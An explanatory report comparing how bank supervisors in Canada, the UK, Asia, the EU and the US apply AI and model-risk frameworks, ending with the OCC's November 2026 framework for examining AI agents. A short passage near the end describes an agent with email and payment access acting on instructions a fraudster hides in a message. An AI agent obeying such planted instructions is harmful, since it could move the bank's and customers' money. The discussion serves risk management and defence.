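### Canada and the United Kingdom on models

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a cybersecurity self-assessment in 2013 that was not entirely voluntary. It encouraged institutions to use the template but added that it might ask them to complete it. For models, OSFI now has Guideline E-23, which it published in final form in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027.

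E-23 consists of principles, and institutions decide how to apply them in proportion to their risk. It covers federally regulated financial institutions of any size, including insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

Suppose the $60 billion bank from the discussion of US model guidance also has a Canadian subsidiary, and both use the same language model to estimate customers' incomes. The US guidance excludes the system because it is generative. In Canada the subsidiary would probably have to list it in an inventory, rate its risk and have someone review it. The bank could apply a different standard in each country, but it would probably find it easier to apply the Canadian one in both.

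OSFI's guidelines are not law either, and the superintendent would need separate grounds, such as an unsafe or unsound practice, to order a bank to change its conduct. But OSFI can take poor model management into account when it rates an institution. OSFI has made no promise like the one US agencies made in April 2026.

The approach of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, falls between those of Canada and Hong Kong. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since 17 May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. It covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expected these banks to assess themselves against the principles before the start date and plan how to fix any gaps. They should update the assessment every year and be able to provide it on request. Each bank must also make a named senior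 manager responsible for model risk. UK law allows the regulator to hold senior managers personally to account, so that manager has a strong reason to follow the principles closely, whatever their legal status.

### The five questions compared

| Instrument | Binding rule behind it? | Do examiners use it? | Does departing cost anything? | Alternatives accepted? | Can a bank contest a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
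| Hong Kong, C-RAF | Yes, a statutory guideline | Yes, they review the results | Yes, closer supervision and ultimately doubts about the licence | Some group or head-office results | Some formal decisions only |
| Singapore, technology risk | Yes, two notices | Yes | Fines for notices; a worse risk assessment for guidelines | Yes for guidelines, no for notices | Some formal decisions only |
| Singapore, AI | No notice specific to AI | Probably from October 2027 | Probably a worse risk assessment | Yes, each firm chooses its method | Some formal decisions only |
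| EU, DORA | It is the rule | Yes | Yes, penalties | Little, beyond allowance for size and risk | Yes, formal decisions in court |
| Canada, E-23 | Only general powers | Probably from May 2027 | Probably a worse rating | Yes, within the principles | Formal decisions in court |
| UK, SS1/23 | Partly, through rules on capital models and risk controls | Yes, on request | Probably, including for the named manager | Yes, within the principles | Formal decisions before a tribunal |

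C-RAF and DORA are formal requirements, so hidden compulsion is hardly an issue. The Singaporean AI guidelines and E-23 could still become de facto requirements, but their entries in the third column from the right are forecasts until examiners start work under them. The last column varies least, because banks everywhere can challenge a formal order more easily than an examiner's opinion, and open compulsion has done little to change that.

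Giving frameworks force has made banks' duties clearer in Hong Kong and Singapore. A bank in Hong Kong knows which maturity level its supervisor expects, whereas a bank in Texas read conflicting official statements about the CAT's baseline. Singapore's four-hour limit is less open to interpretation than the "appropriate" safeguards in the US interagency guidelines. But a limit that suits a large retail bank may fit a small specialist one badly, and an examiner has less freedom to ignore it.

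Whether a supervisor seeks public comment depends more on its habits than on whether the document is legally binding. MAS consulted for eleven weeks on non-binding guidelines, while the FFIEC held no such consultation before it released the CAT. The MAS consultation gave financial firms time to respond in detail, and the regional trade association ASIFMA (2026) strongly supported the aim of responsible AI adoption. MAS first proposed a single 12-month transition period but now gives firms a second year for the harder half, which suggests that the comments mattered.

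Making frameworks compulsory does not seem to speed up their revision. The HKMA reviewed C-RAF within four years, a better record than that of the CAT, which was revised only once, in 2017. But in May 2026 HKMA (2026) still referred banks to version 2.0, which was by then more than five years old. DORA took over four years from proposal to application. OSFI published its draft of E-23 in November 2023, and the guideline will take effect three and a half years later, a long time for any document that covers AI.

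Evidence on box-ticking is the most limited. Deloitte sells help with every stage of C-RAF, from the risk rating to the simulated attack, and a bank can buy a completed form without learning much from it. The simulated attack is harder to fake because the result depends on whether testers get in. The CAT had no comparable test. Low-risk banks in Hong Kong are exempt from the simulated attack, so for them C-RAF remains mostly a questionnaire.

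The Hong Kong researchers looked for better evidence by surveying 22 institutions between January 2019 and June 2021, combining the answers with public data and comparing banks' cybersecurity performance with that of their peers. They considered effectiveness "unclear" at the outset and asked whether banks' investments were worth the cost. Their method can show which banks do better than others under C-RAF, but not easily whether C-RAF made them safer, because the HKMA requires every bank to take part and there is no similar group of banks without it for comparison.

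## How far AI risk frameworks have moved into bank examinations

US supervisors have published nothing like Singapore's AI guidelines, which apply to every financial institution, but American banks have three less formal documents. NIST issued a voluntary framework for all industries in January 2023, and an industry coalition adapted it for financial firms in February 2026 with the Treasury's backing. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released a framework for state examiners in September 2026. Examiners were questioning banks about AI by June 2026, but there is no public sign that they make banks complete NIST's framework or the industry's version of it.

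### NIST's framework for AI

In January 2021 Congress directed NIST by law to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) two years later. It lists 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example at a bank with a website chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | The board decides who may approve a new AI tool |
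| Map | Works out what a system is for and whom it could harm | Staff note that customers will rely on the chatbot for information about fees |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Staff check a sample of its answers every month |
| Manage | Decides which risks to act on, and acts | The bank blocks questions about fees after finding errors |

The outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are very general. For example, one outcome under the Measure function is that the organisation examines and documents an AI system's privacy risk. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how to do that and how much risk to accept. The framework also has no equivalent of the four tiers in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, so a bank cannot use it to report a tier to its board.

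In July 2024, NIST added a supplement on generative AI that lists 12 kinds of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended revising the main framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Such a revision would make little difference to lenders because their duty not to discriminate comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The financial industry's version is still based on NIST's January 2023 text.

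NIST's AI risk framework is too general to serve as an examiner's checklist. A software vendor complained in its newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, that the framework lacks the "prescriptive, sector-specific controls that examiners expect to see". The FFIEC built the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) to fill a similar gap in cybersecurity, but for AI the industry filled the gap before supervisors did.

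### The version for financial firms

The Cyber Risk Institute, the coalition that maintains the CRI Profile for cybersecurity, launched the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) on 12 February 2026. According to the vendor's newsletter, 108 institutions were involved. The U.S. Treasury announced the framework the following week, together with a lexicon of AI terms. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits the work to a committee through which federal and state financial regulators coordinate, and to an AI group of the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, the industry body that had commented on the CAT.

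Supervisors were therefore close to the project, but an industry coalition published the resources and a department that does not examine banks promoted them. Banks could easily miss this distinction. Kuehner-Hebert (2026), in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, told community bankers that "regulators" were helping them. The article lists the framework and the lexicon as the first two of six planned resources.

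The FS AI RMF has four main parts. A firm fills in a questionnaire to find its "adoption stage", then looks up the control objectives for that stage in a matrix. A guidebook explains how to put the objectives into practice, and a reference guide of more than 400 pages contains examples of evidence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's note to clients, advises auditors to pay close attention to the reference guide.

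According to KPMG, the FS AI RMF draws on sources including the CRI Profile, FFIEC guidance, the EU's AI Act, Singapore's AI guidelines and SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk. These texts differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't apply to a US bank with no European business. Singapore's guidelines were still a draft in February 2026, and US agencies withdrew SR 11-7 two months after the framework's launch. A bank that adopts the framework may therefore continue practices that its supervisors no longer recommend.

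### Four stages and 230 objectives

The number of objectives depends on how much a firm uses AI. The totals in this table come from FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook*.

| Stage | Use of AI | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Little or none in operation | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | A few low-risk uses | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | More complex systems, which may involve sensitive data or outside services | 193 | 67 |
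| Embedded | A significant part of operations and decisions | 230 | 37 |

American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* presents the framework's stages as a way to keep banks from wasting resources on controls they do not yet need. The stages do this for a bank with almost no AI, but its number of objectives increases sixfold once it starts using AI for a few simple tasks. That is an odd incentive in a framework meant to speed up adoption, since a small bank might be tempted to describe itself as being at the Initial stage for as long as it can.

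The stages are also easy to misread. FTI Consulting calls a firm's stage its "maturity level", and Lowenstein Sandler calls the questionnaire a "maturity-based" self-assessment. A higher maturity level in the CAT meant that a bank had better controls, whereas a higher stage in the FS AI RMF means only that the bank uses more AI and has more to control. Both use the word "evolving", so a director who remembers it as a good result in a CAT report could mistake it for one in the FS AI RMF.

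### A community bank's assessment

The hypothetical $600 million Texas bank has to find out where it uses AI before it can fill in the questionnaire. Staff may be using free chatbots without permission, and vendors may have added AI to software the bank bought years ago. *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, a guide from the accounting firm BNN, also makes identifying where AI is in use the first step.

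The bank finds two tools, a writing assistant for staff and a chatbot on its website. The questionnaire covers six factors, according to *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial institutions* (2026).

| Factor | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Effect on the business | The tools draft letters and answer simple questions; they make no decisions about customers |
| Governance | The security officer approves new tools |
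| Deployment | Two tools, both in limited use |
| Outside providers | Vendors supply both |
| Objectives | To save staff time; the bank has no plans for AI in lending |
| Sensitivity of data | Staff may not enter customer records, and the chatbot cannot see accounts |

These answers most likely put the bank at Minimal, with 126 objectives. Suppose the company that runs its main banking system then switches on an AI feature that checks payments for fraud. The feature uses customers' payment records, so the bank would probably move to Evolving and have 67 more objectives to meet, even though nobody there had decided to use more AI.

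Each objective has a number that ties it to one of NIST's outcomes. For example, Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) discusses an objective numbered Manage 3.1.5. It belongs under NIST's Manage 3.1, which is that an organisation regularly monitors the risks of AI resources from third parties and applies and documents controls over them. For an objective of this kind, the bank might keep a file on its chatbot containing:

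- the part of the contract that obliges the vendor to give notice before it changes the underlying model
- the name of the manager responsible for the chatbot
- the results of a monthly check on 200 conversations
- a record of the last time staff practised switching the chatbot off.

The monthly check is the most informative item, but only if the bank has decided in advance what error rate is too high. If staff find three wrong answers in 200, the observed error rate is 1.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A 4% error rate may be tolerable for questions about opening hours but not for questions about overdraft fees. The file should therefore include a threshold and what the manager did when the chatbot's error rate exceeded it.

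The total effort is hard to estimate. The federal agencies thought the CAT took a bank of this size 120 hours a year. If each of the 126 objectives took one hour, the FS AI RMF would take about as long for the bank's two tools, neither of which makes decisions. At five hours per objective, it would take 630 hours, or nearly a third of one employee's working year.

### The state examiners' framework

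CSBS released its AI Supervisory Framework on 16 September 2026. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, CSBS called the framework a resource for state examiners assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, which include many mortgage lenders and money transmitters. The framework contains questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

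State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* puts the number at 3,472, with combined assets of more than $8.38 trillion, or 33% of the industry's total. The framework is therefore relevant to most banks but a minority of assets, because most of the very largest banks have national charters. The average state-chartered bank has about $2.4 billion in assets and is unlikely to have an AI specialist who could argue with an examiner about method.

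CSBS cannot require anything of a bank, and each state agency decides how to use the framework. Massachusetts added the ransomware questionnaire to its request list about six months after an update. If a state moved as fast with the AI questions, its banks would see them in request letters in the spring of 2027.

For many small, healthy banks, the FDIC or the Federal Reserve can accept a state agency's examination in place of its own every other time. Because the 2026 limits on findings bind only federal examiners, a small bank could face firmer criticism of its AI when the state examines it than when a federal agency does.

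*State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026), published two months after the framework's release, says state regulators are giving firms "more concrete expectations" for documenting their use of AI. CSBS wrote the framework for examiners, but a bank that knows which documents an examiner may request will naturally prepare them.

State insurance supervisors have gone a little further. Twelve states have been piloting an AI questionnaire for insurers, some of them during examinations, according to working-group papers from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin also names the NIST AI RMF as a framework on which insurers may base their AI programmes.

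### How the designs compare with the CAT

| | CAT | NIST AI RMF | FS AI RMF | CSBS framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Federal and state bank supervisors | A federal standards agency | An industry coalition, with Treasury backing | The state supervisors' association |
| Intended users | Banks, though examiners soon used it too | Any organisation | Financial firms and their vendors | State examiners |
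| Main contents | 39 risk ratings and 494 statements | 72 outcomes | A questionnaire and 230 control objectives | Questions, document requests and risk tiers |
| Levels | Five, for the quality of controls | None | Four, for the extent of AI use | Tiers of risk |

The FS AI RMF looks most like the CAT. Both start with a profile of the bank and continue with a long list of controls, and a small bank can work through either without designing its own method. But unlike a CAT result, an FS AI RMF adoption stage does not describe the bank's controls, so an examiner would have to look at the evidence behind each objective.

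The CSBS framework is closer to the FFIEC's 2014 pilot examinations because supervisors wrote both for examiners. In cybersecurity, the form for banks came after the pilot, but for AI, the Cyber Risk Institute published a form for banks seven months before CSBS published its questions.

### What examiners have asked for so far

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) found that federal financial regulators oversaw AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations, though some had carried out examinations focused on AI.

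The most detailed account of examinations since then is a June 2026 Reuters report, published in The Daily Record as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Three unnamed people said examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked who could shut a system down, whether an AI tool could reach data beyond its authorised limits, and how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. One of the three said AI came up in every bank examination.

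The sources told Reuters that supervisors were "not yet being prescriptive". They were relying on model risk management, third-party oversight and consumer protection law. The Reuters report does not mention the FS AI RMF, which was then four months old. The framework's objectives cover some of the same topics, including vendors, so a bank that had gathered evidence for them would have found the examiners' questions easier to answer. That overlap is poor evidence that examiners were using the framework, because any competent examiner would ask who can switch a system off.

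Two of the frameworks that Reuters named are poorly suited to AI. The agencies' new model risk guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and examiners' questions about vendors are much the same for a chatbot as for a cash machine. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) warned in August that examiners were already asking banks of every size how they governed the excluded systems. CIMCON sells model management software, but its warning is consistent with what Reuters' sources said.

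State examiners have had their own AI framework since September, and national bank examiners have had one from the OCC since November. BNN's guide for banks, however, states that formal examination procedures for AI do not yet exist.

### Aid to adoption or future checklist

Treasury officials present the FS AI RMF as a way to get banks to use more AI. Paras Malik, the department's chief AI officer, said it would help institutions "move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve made a similar argument about supervision in July 2026, saying that low-risk uses of AI should be supervised less strictly, as Campbell reported. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* stresses that banks can scale the controls to their stage of AI adoption, and Illinois Lawyer Now notes that nobody has to implement them.

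Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers expect the voluntary period to be short. They predict that the framework will become "examination scaffolding", as FFIEC standards did for information technology, and that examiners will want to know where a bank has implemented each control and who is responsible for it. They warn that "narrative explanations will not suffice" during examinations. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup* also predicts that the framework will become a de facto reference. Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services* is more cautious. It describes the framework as voluntary but says it creates structured expectations.

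Law firms and vendors earn money from banks that take a framework seriously, so their predictions should carry somewhat less weight. The comparison with FFIEC standards is also inexact, because the FFIEC's members wrote those standards for their own examiners, while the FS AI RMF comes from the industry. The industry's own CRI Profile is a better precedent, and after eight years no federal agency requires it.

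But the Treasury's announcement gives the lawyers some support. In it, the Treasury describes the new resources as practical tools for "financial institutions, regulators, and technology providers" and expects the shared vocabulary to make supervision more consistent. According to its own text, as quoted in Illinois Lawyer Now, the framework "synthesizes global standards and supervisory expectations". A bank that declines to adopt an objective might then have to explain why it does not consider that objective a supervisory expectation.

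The Cyber Risk Institute is also seeking wider recognition for the FS AI RMF. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, it recommended citing the framework alongside NIST's in an appendix to the board's report on sound practices for AI. The citation would not be binding, but it would give examiners a legitimate reason to raise the framework.

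Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in a September 2026 opinion article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already have tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely. If supervisors agree, they have little reason to adopt an outside list of 230 objectives. Bowman seemed less sure in May, when she said the agencies should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

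### The five questions

| | NIST AI RMF | FS AI RMF | CSBS framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding rule behind it? | Only general ones, such as the security guidelines and fair lending law | The same | The same, plus each state's examination powers |
| Do examiners use it? | No public sign that they ask for it | No public sign that they ask for it | Yes, it is for examiners, though each state decides how far |
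| Does departing from it cost anything? | Probably not | Probably not yet, beyond time spent explaining another method | Too early to tell |
| Do examiners accept alternatives? | Yes, as far as is known | Yes, as far as is known | Probably, as long as the bank can answer the questions |
| Can the bank contest a finding? | Through the federal agencies' appeals | The same | Through each state's own process |

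The NIST AI RMF has moved the least into bank examinations, and may never move much further on its own, because it is too general for examiners to assess banks against. The FS AI RMF resembles the CAT in the weeks after its release, except that supervisors had already announced they would use the CAT. The CSBS framework was designed as part of supervision but has been out for less than three months.

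The consequences of falling short are hard to judge in all three cases. The Texas bank's chatbot could fail half of the 126 objectives without threatening to cause the material harm on which most federal findings now depend. A faulty fraud detection system could do real damage, and an examiner who criticised it might well use the FS AI RMF to illustrate what was missing.

The FS AI RMF is therefore most likely to become a de facto requirement indirectly, without anyone telling a bank to use it. Suppose a state examiner asks the Texas bank for its AI inventory, its risk assessment and its evidence of vendor oversight. The bank has none of these in a usable form and finds a free framework with the Treasury's name attached and 400 pages of sample evidence. It adopts the framework, and so do its neighbours. A few years later, examiners have seen the framework at so many banks that any other approach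 looks strange to them.

### State laws that credit a framework

A legislature can also give a voluntary framework legal force by rewarding its use, for example with a legal defence. A bank that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it gives up that defence while its competitors have it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits a few practices, including using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised AI risk framework. The FS AI RMF could plausibly qualify because it adapts NIST's work, but the act does not name it.

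The defence helps banks less than it helps most companies. Under the act, a federally insured financial institution that follows banking law already counts as complying with the ban on discrimination. The other prohibitions, which include using AI to encourage self-harm, have little bearing on the Texas bank's writing assistant and chatbot.

Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI act that required companies using AI for important decisions, such as lending, to run a risk management programme. The act made the NIST AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable, and it gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the framework. It also treated a bank as compliant if its supervisor examined it under sufficiently similar AI guidance, which would have given banks a reason to want such guidance. The legislature rewrote the act in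 2026, before those duties took effect, and moved away from risk management programmes towards notices and explanations for consumers. NIST's framework therefore probably matters much less in Colorado than the 2024 text suggested.

In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's original act, according to Orrick's survey of AI law. The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order sought a single national policy on AI (Venable, 2026), and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens (America's Credit Unions, *AI framework calls on regulators to address sector-specific uses*, 2026). If Congress overrode the Texas act, banks would lose its defence for following a recognised framework, but they would no longer need it because the act's prohibitions would go too.

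## How examiners assess AI agents

In April 2026, US agencies excluded AI agents, which take actions such as paying an invoice, from their model risk guidance. Examiners kept asking about AI under older rules. On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework meant mainly for generative AI and agents. The agency wrote that the framework creates no expectations for banks, but it published the text, so every bank can read what an examiner may ask.

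### What the OCC published

The OCC announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. It comes from Executive Order 14434, which the Federal Register published on 2 October. In a footnote, the OCC defines it as the technologies that a federal statute calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term covers ordinary software and does not imply superhuman ability.

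The framework is about fifteen pages long, plus a glossary. Its sixteen components describe how AI can affect areas of control that examiners mostly know already. The OCC grouped the components under six pillars, and two components each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations, not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | A question about an agent that pays invoices |
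|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may it make, and who may start it? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it lose before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | Who approves a payment to a new supplier? |
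| Oversight | Governance and accountability; the human controls again; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which manager is responsible for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity again | Can staff stop it and pay invoices by hand? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that the approval step worked last month? |

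The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank has an operational problem, just as it would if a clerk had made the mistake. Examiners can therefore fit most of their questions about agents into work they already do on payments, vendors or security.

The component covering a system's purpose changes most with agents. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down what a system is and is not for, which data it can access and which actions it can take. The record may also cover who "or what" can start the system, because one agent can start another. The bank would write the record before deploying the system and revise it after any material change.

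An examiner at the hypothetical national bank with $60 billion in assets could start with that record. The examiner might pick one agent from the bank's inventory, compare its written permissions with those in the payment system, and ask staff to show how they would switch it off. The examiner might then request a month of the agent's logs to check whether people approved the payments that the bank's policy said they would. An opinion article in American Banker suggests a quicker test, which is whether the bank could name the individual responsible for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call.

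The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene.

Human approval and monitoring can both be in place and still fail to prevent errors. An underwriter who must approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and will probably accept most of them unread. If an agent makes 20 payments a minute and its monitor needs 15 minutes to spot a fault and stop the agent, 300 payments will go out first. Errors can also get past several approvers. In August 2020, three people approved a transfer in which Citibank mistakenly sent about $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The OCC suggests that banks might match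 the level of human involvement to factors such as an agent's operating volume, which at least directs examiners to check whether human oversight can keep up with the agent.

### A simple agent that can move money

A bank may sort its uses of AI into risk tiers, and the OCC includes an illustrative method and sample tier definitions. The OCC wants examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

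Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could affect the classification, including the sensitivity of the data and how easily the bank can explain a result. Four of them account for most of the difference in the OCC's example. Suppose the $60 billion bank has an agent that follows fixed rules, with no machine learning, and pays suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000 whenever they match a purchase order. The bank also has one of the most capable language models on the market, but staff use it only for first drafts of internal memos.

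| Factor | Payment agent | Drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Money goes to the wrong account | A memo contains an error |
| Reversibility | The bank must ask for the money back | Staff delete or correct the draft |
| Autonomy | It pays without approval | A person decides whether to use each draft |
| Permissions | The payment system and the list of suppliers | Documents it can read but not change or send |

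The payment agent is riskier on all four factors, though the absolute risk is small. If it handles 400 invoices a day, it can pay out at most $4 million daily. A bank of this size that earns 1% of its assets makes $600 million a year, so losing a whole day's payments would reduce its annual profit by less than 1%. An examiner would struggle to call that material harm, which most findings have required since November.

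Suppose the bank then widens the same software's permissions so that it can send up to $50 million at a time to the bank's trading partners. Ten bad transfers could now cost most of a year's profit, even though the software is no more complex than before.

The ranking can also change when a drafting tool's output is used more widely than its owners expected. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the result. Although this was an ordinary drafting use, the text may shape examinations at any of the OCC's 986 institutions, so human review was the control that mattered. Another opinion article in American Banker lists "know where the output goes" among its first principles of governance, which is a useful check on any system that a bank has labelled low-risk because it only drafts text.

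Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, made the OCC's point in a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board. It imagined a bank using one model to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter and make payments for its treasury. The technology is identical in all three uses, but the risks "differ radically". Certavixx argued that rules based on the type of technology would be too strict for the summaries and too lax for older software with control over money.

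The credit recommendations are the hardest of Certavixx's three uses to classify. They are low-risk if the underwriter weighs each one, but much riskier if the underwriter approves them by habit. Under the OCC's approach, a bank may consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a use, so adding an approver could move an agent to a lower tier. Under the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT), by contrast, a bank rated its inherent risk before considering any controls. The OCC's method reflects how agents work more realistically, but it gives a bank an easy way to lower a risk rating without reducing the risk, so examiners would have to check whether the approver ever rejects a recommendation.

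### How far the disclaimers go

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) gives the fullest account of the OCC's disclaimers. The OCC says it is not establishing supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and it does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their AI or how they manage its risks. Examiners may also use the framework at community banks, but should adapt their work to the bank's size and complexity.

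The OCC was less guarded when it launched the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT). In 2023 it issued a work programme for cybersecurity examinations. ICBA's *OCC releases cybersecurity supervision work program* (2023) summarised the programme's disclaimers for community bankers.

| | CAT, 2015 | Cybersecurity work programme, 2023 | AI framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Banks | Examiners | Examiners |
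| Self-assessment with it | "Optional" | Not required | Not expected |
| What examiners do with it | "Will use" it to supplement their work | Use it with other procedures | "May use" it |

A bank that declines something optional may still suspect that its examiner wanted it done. The OCC removes most of the reason for that suspicion by writing that it does not expect a self-assessment. The change from "will" to "may" is also a real concession, but it makes examinations less predictable, because one examiner may work through all sixteen components while another may never open the document.

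The OCC is similarly careful in the body of the framework, describing what banks "may" or "could" do and avoiding the "should" of the 2011 model risk guidance. But these options can still affect what a bank does, because the agency that examines it wrote them. For example, the OCC states early on that banks are not required to define a separate risk appetite for AI (the amount of AI risk the board is willing to accept). According to Morrison Foerster, it then writes in the governance component that the board and senior managers "may establish" one. A cautious compliance officer who reads both passages will probably draft the risk appetite statement.

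The OCC could have avoided this effect by keeping the framework private, but banks would then have had to guess what examiners wanted, and those with well-connected lawyers would have guessed better. Publication also lets a bank object if an examiner treats an example as a requirement. The drawback is that banks will prepare for the questions they expect. Morrison Foerster advises readers that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that follows this advice will assess itself against a document the OCC did not expect it to use that way.

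No binding rule backs the framework itself, so the answer to the first of the five questions depends on which law applies to a particular agent. An agent that can access customer records falls under the interagency security guidelines, and one that helps decide on loans falls under fair lending law. Neither would apply if a bank left an internal scheduling agent out of every inventory.

Examiners may use the framework, but nobody outside the OCC yet knows how many do. The framework was a month old in early December 2026.

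Ignoring the document has no direct consequences for a bank, since the OCC did not ask it to do anything. But if nobody had kept an inventory and a record of permissions, staff might have to assemble them in a few weeks during an examination. A bank could also receive a lower management rating for poor control of its agents, even if no single weakness justified a formal finding. There is no public evidence that either has happened because of the framework.

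Alternatives should be easier to defend than they were under the CAT. The OCC published no form to complete or score to reach, so a bank can organize its evidence however it likes and let the examiner match it to the sixteen headings. A bank can appeal an examiner's finding as it would any other OCC finding, though the usual reasons not to appeal still apply.

The OCC plans to update the framework regularly in response to feedback and changes in the technology. If it does, it will improve on the FFIEC's record with the CAT. Frequent updates may also discourage banks from treating one version as a checklist, though banks that have already organised their controls around the November text will not welcome a rewrite.

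### Where agents strain an examination

Much of a cybersecurity examination concerns things that stay as the bank left them. If the bank sets a firewall rule in March, an examiner can usually inspect the same rule in September, along with a record of anyone who changed it. Agents are harder to examine, partly because much of what determines their behaviour is outside the bank's control.

A vendor may replace the model behind an agent without telling the bank. The bank's settings stay the same, but the agent may now read an ambiguous invoice differently, and earlier tests no longer reflect its behavior. In June, examiners were asking how banks make sure that vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record. Subcontractors matter because a company that sells agents to banks often rents the underlying model from another company, with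 which the bank has no contract.

A bank can ask for advance notice of changes, pay to keep a fixed version for a time, or run its own checks. If an agent normally misreads 5 of the same 500 test invoices each night and one night misreads 20, something has probably changed, whatever the vendor says. But this test will only catch the kinds of error that the bank thought to cover in its 500 invoices. The OCC suggests that banks might adapt the scope and frequency of their checks when they rely on continuously updated models.

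Permissions tend to grow as well. A bank might first let an agent read invoices, then connect it to email to request missing details, and later let it pay small bills. Each step is sensible on its own, but the combination creates a risk. An agent that only reads email cannot lose money, and one that only pays bills from a fixed list is hard for an outsider to influence. An agent that does both might act on instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a message.

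An agent with four tools has six pairs of tools, and an agent with eight has 28. A manager who approves one new tool at a time may never consider most of these pairs. The OCC suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the bank's attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could get in. That would encourage an examiner to look at all the permissions together, although the written record may be months behind the system.

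Documents also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose an agent built on a language model handles refund requests, and the bank has a report of 300 test runs without a serious error. If the tests resemble real requests, the bank can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. At 2,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 20 serious errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean runs, and would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

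A language model may also give different answers to the same request on different days, so repeating a test once proves little. The OCC calls this non-determinism and suggests that monitoring cover both an agent's average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. Monitoring for infrequent events is much harder, both for the bank to do and for an examiner to assess. An examiner would learn more by watching the bank try to trick the agent in a test system than by reading its testing policy. Such an exercise would resemble Hong Kong's simulated attacks, in which testers try to break into a bank.

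Because tests cannot rule out rare errors, limits on the damage matter more. Certavixx's letter lists several that the Financial Stability Board included in its report:

- a separate identifier for each agent
- a list of prohibited actions
- points at which a person must approve the next step
- two approvals for financial transactions
- a record of what the agent did
- a way to shut it down.

Controls such as shutdown switches and spending caps are comparatively easy to examine. Bank staff can demonstrate a shutdown in minutes, and a spending cap works even if nobody understands why the agent went wrong.

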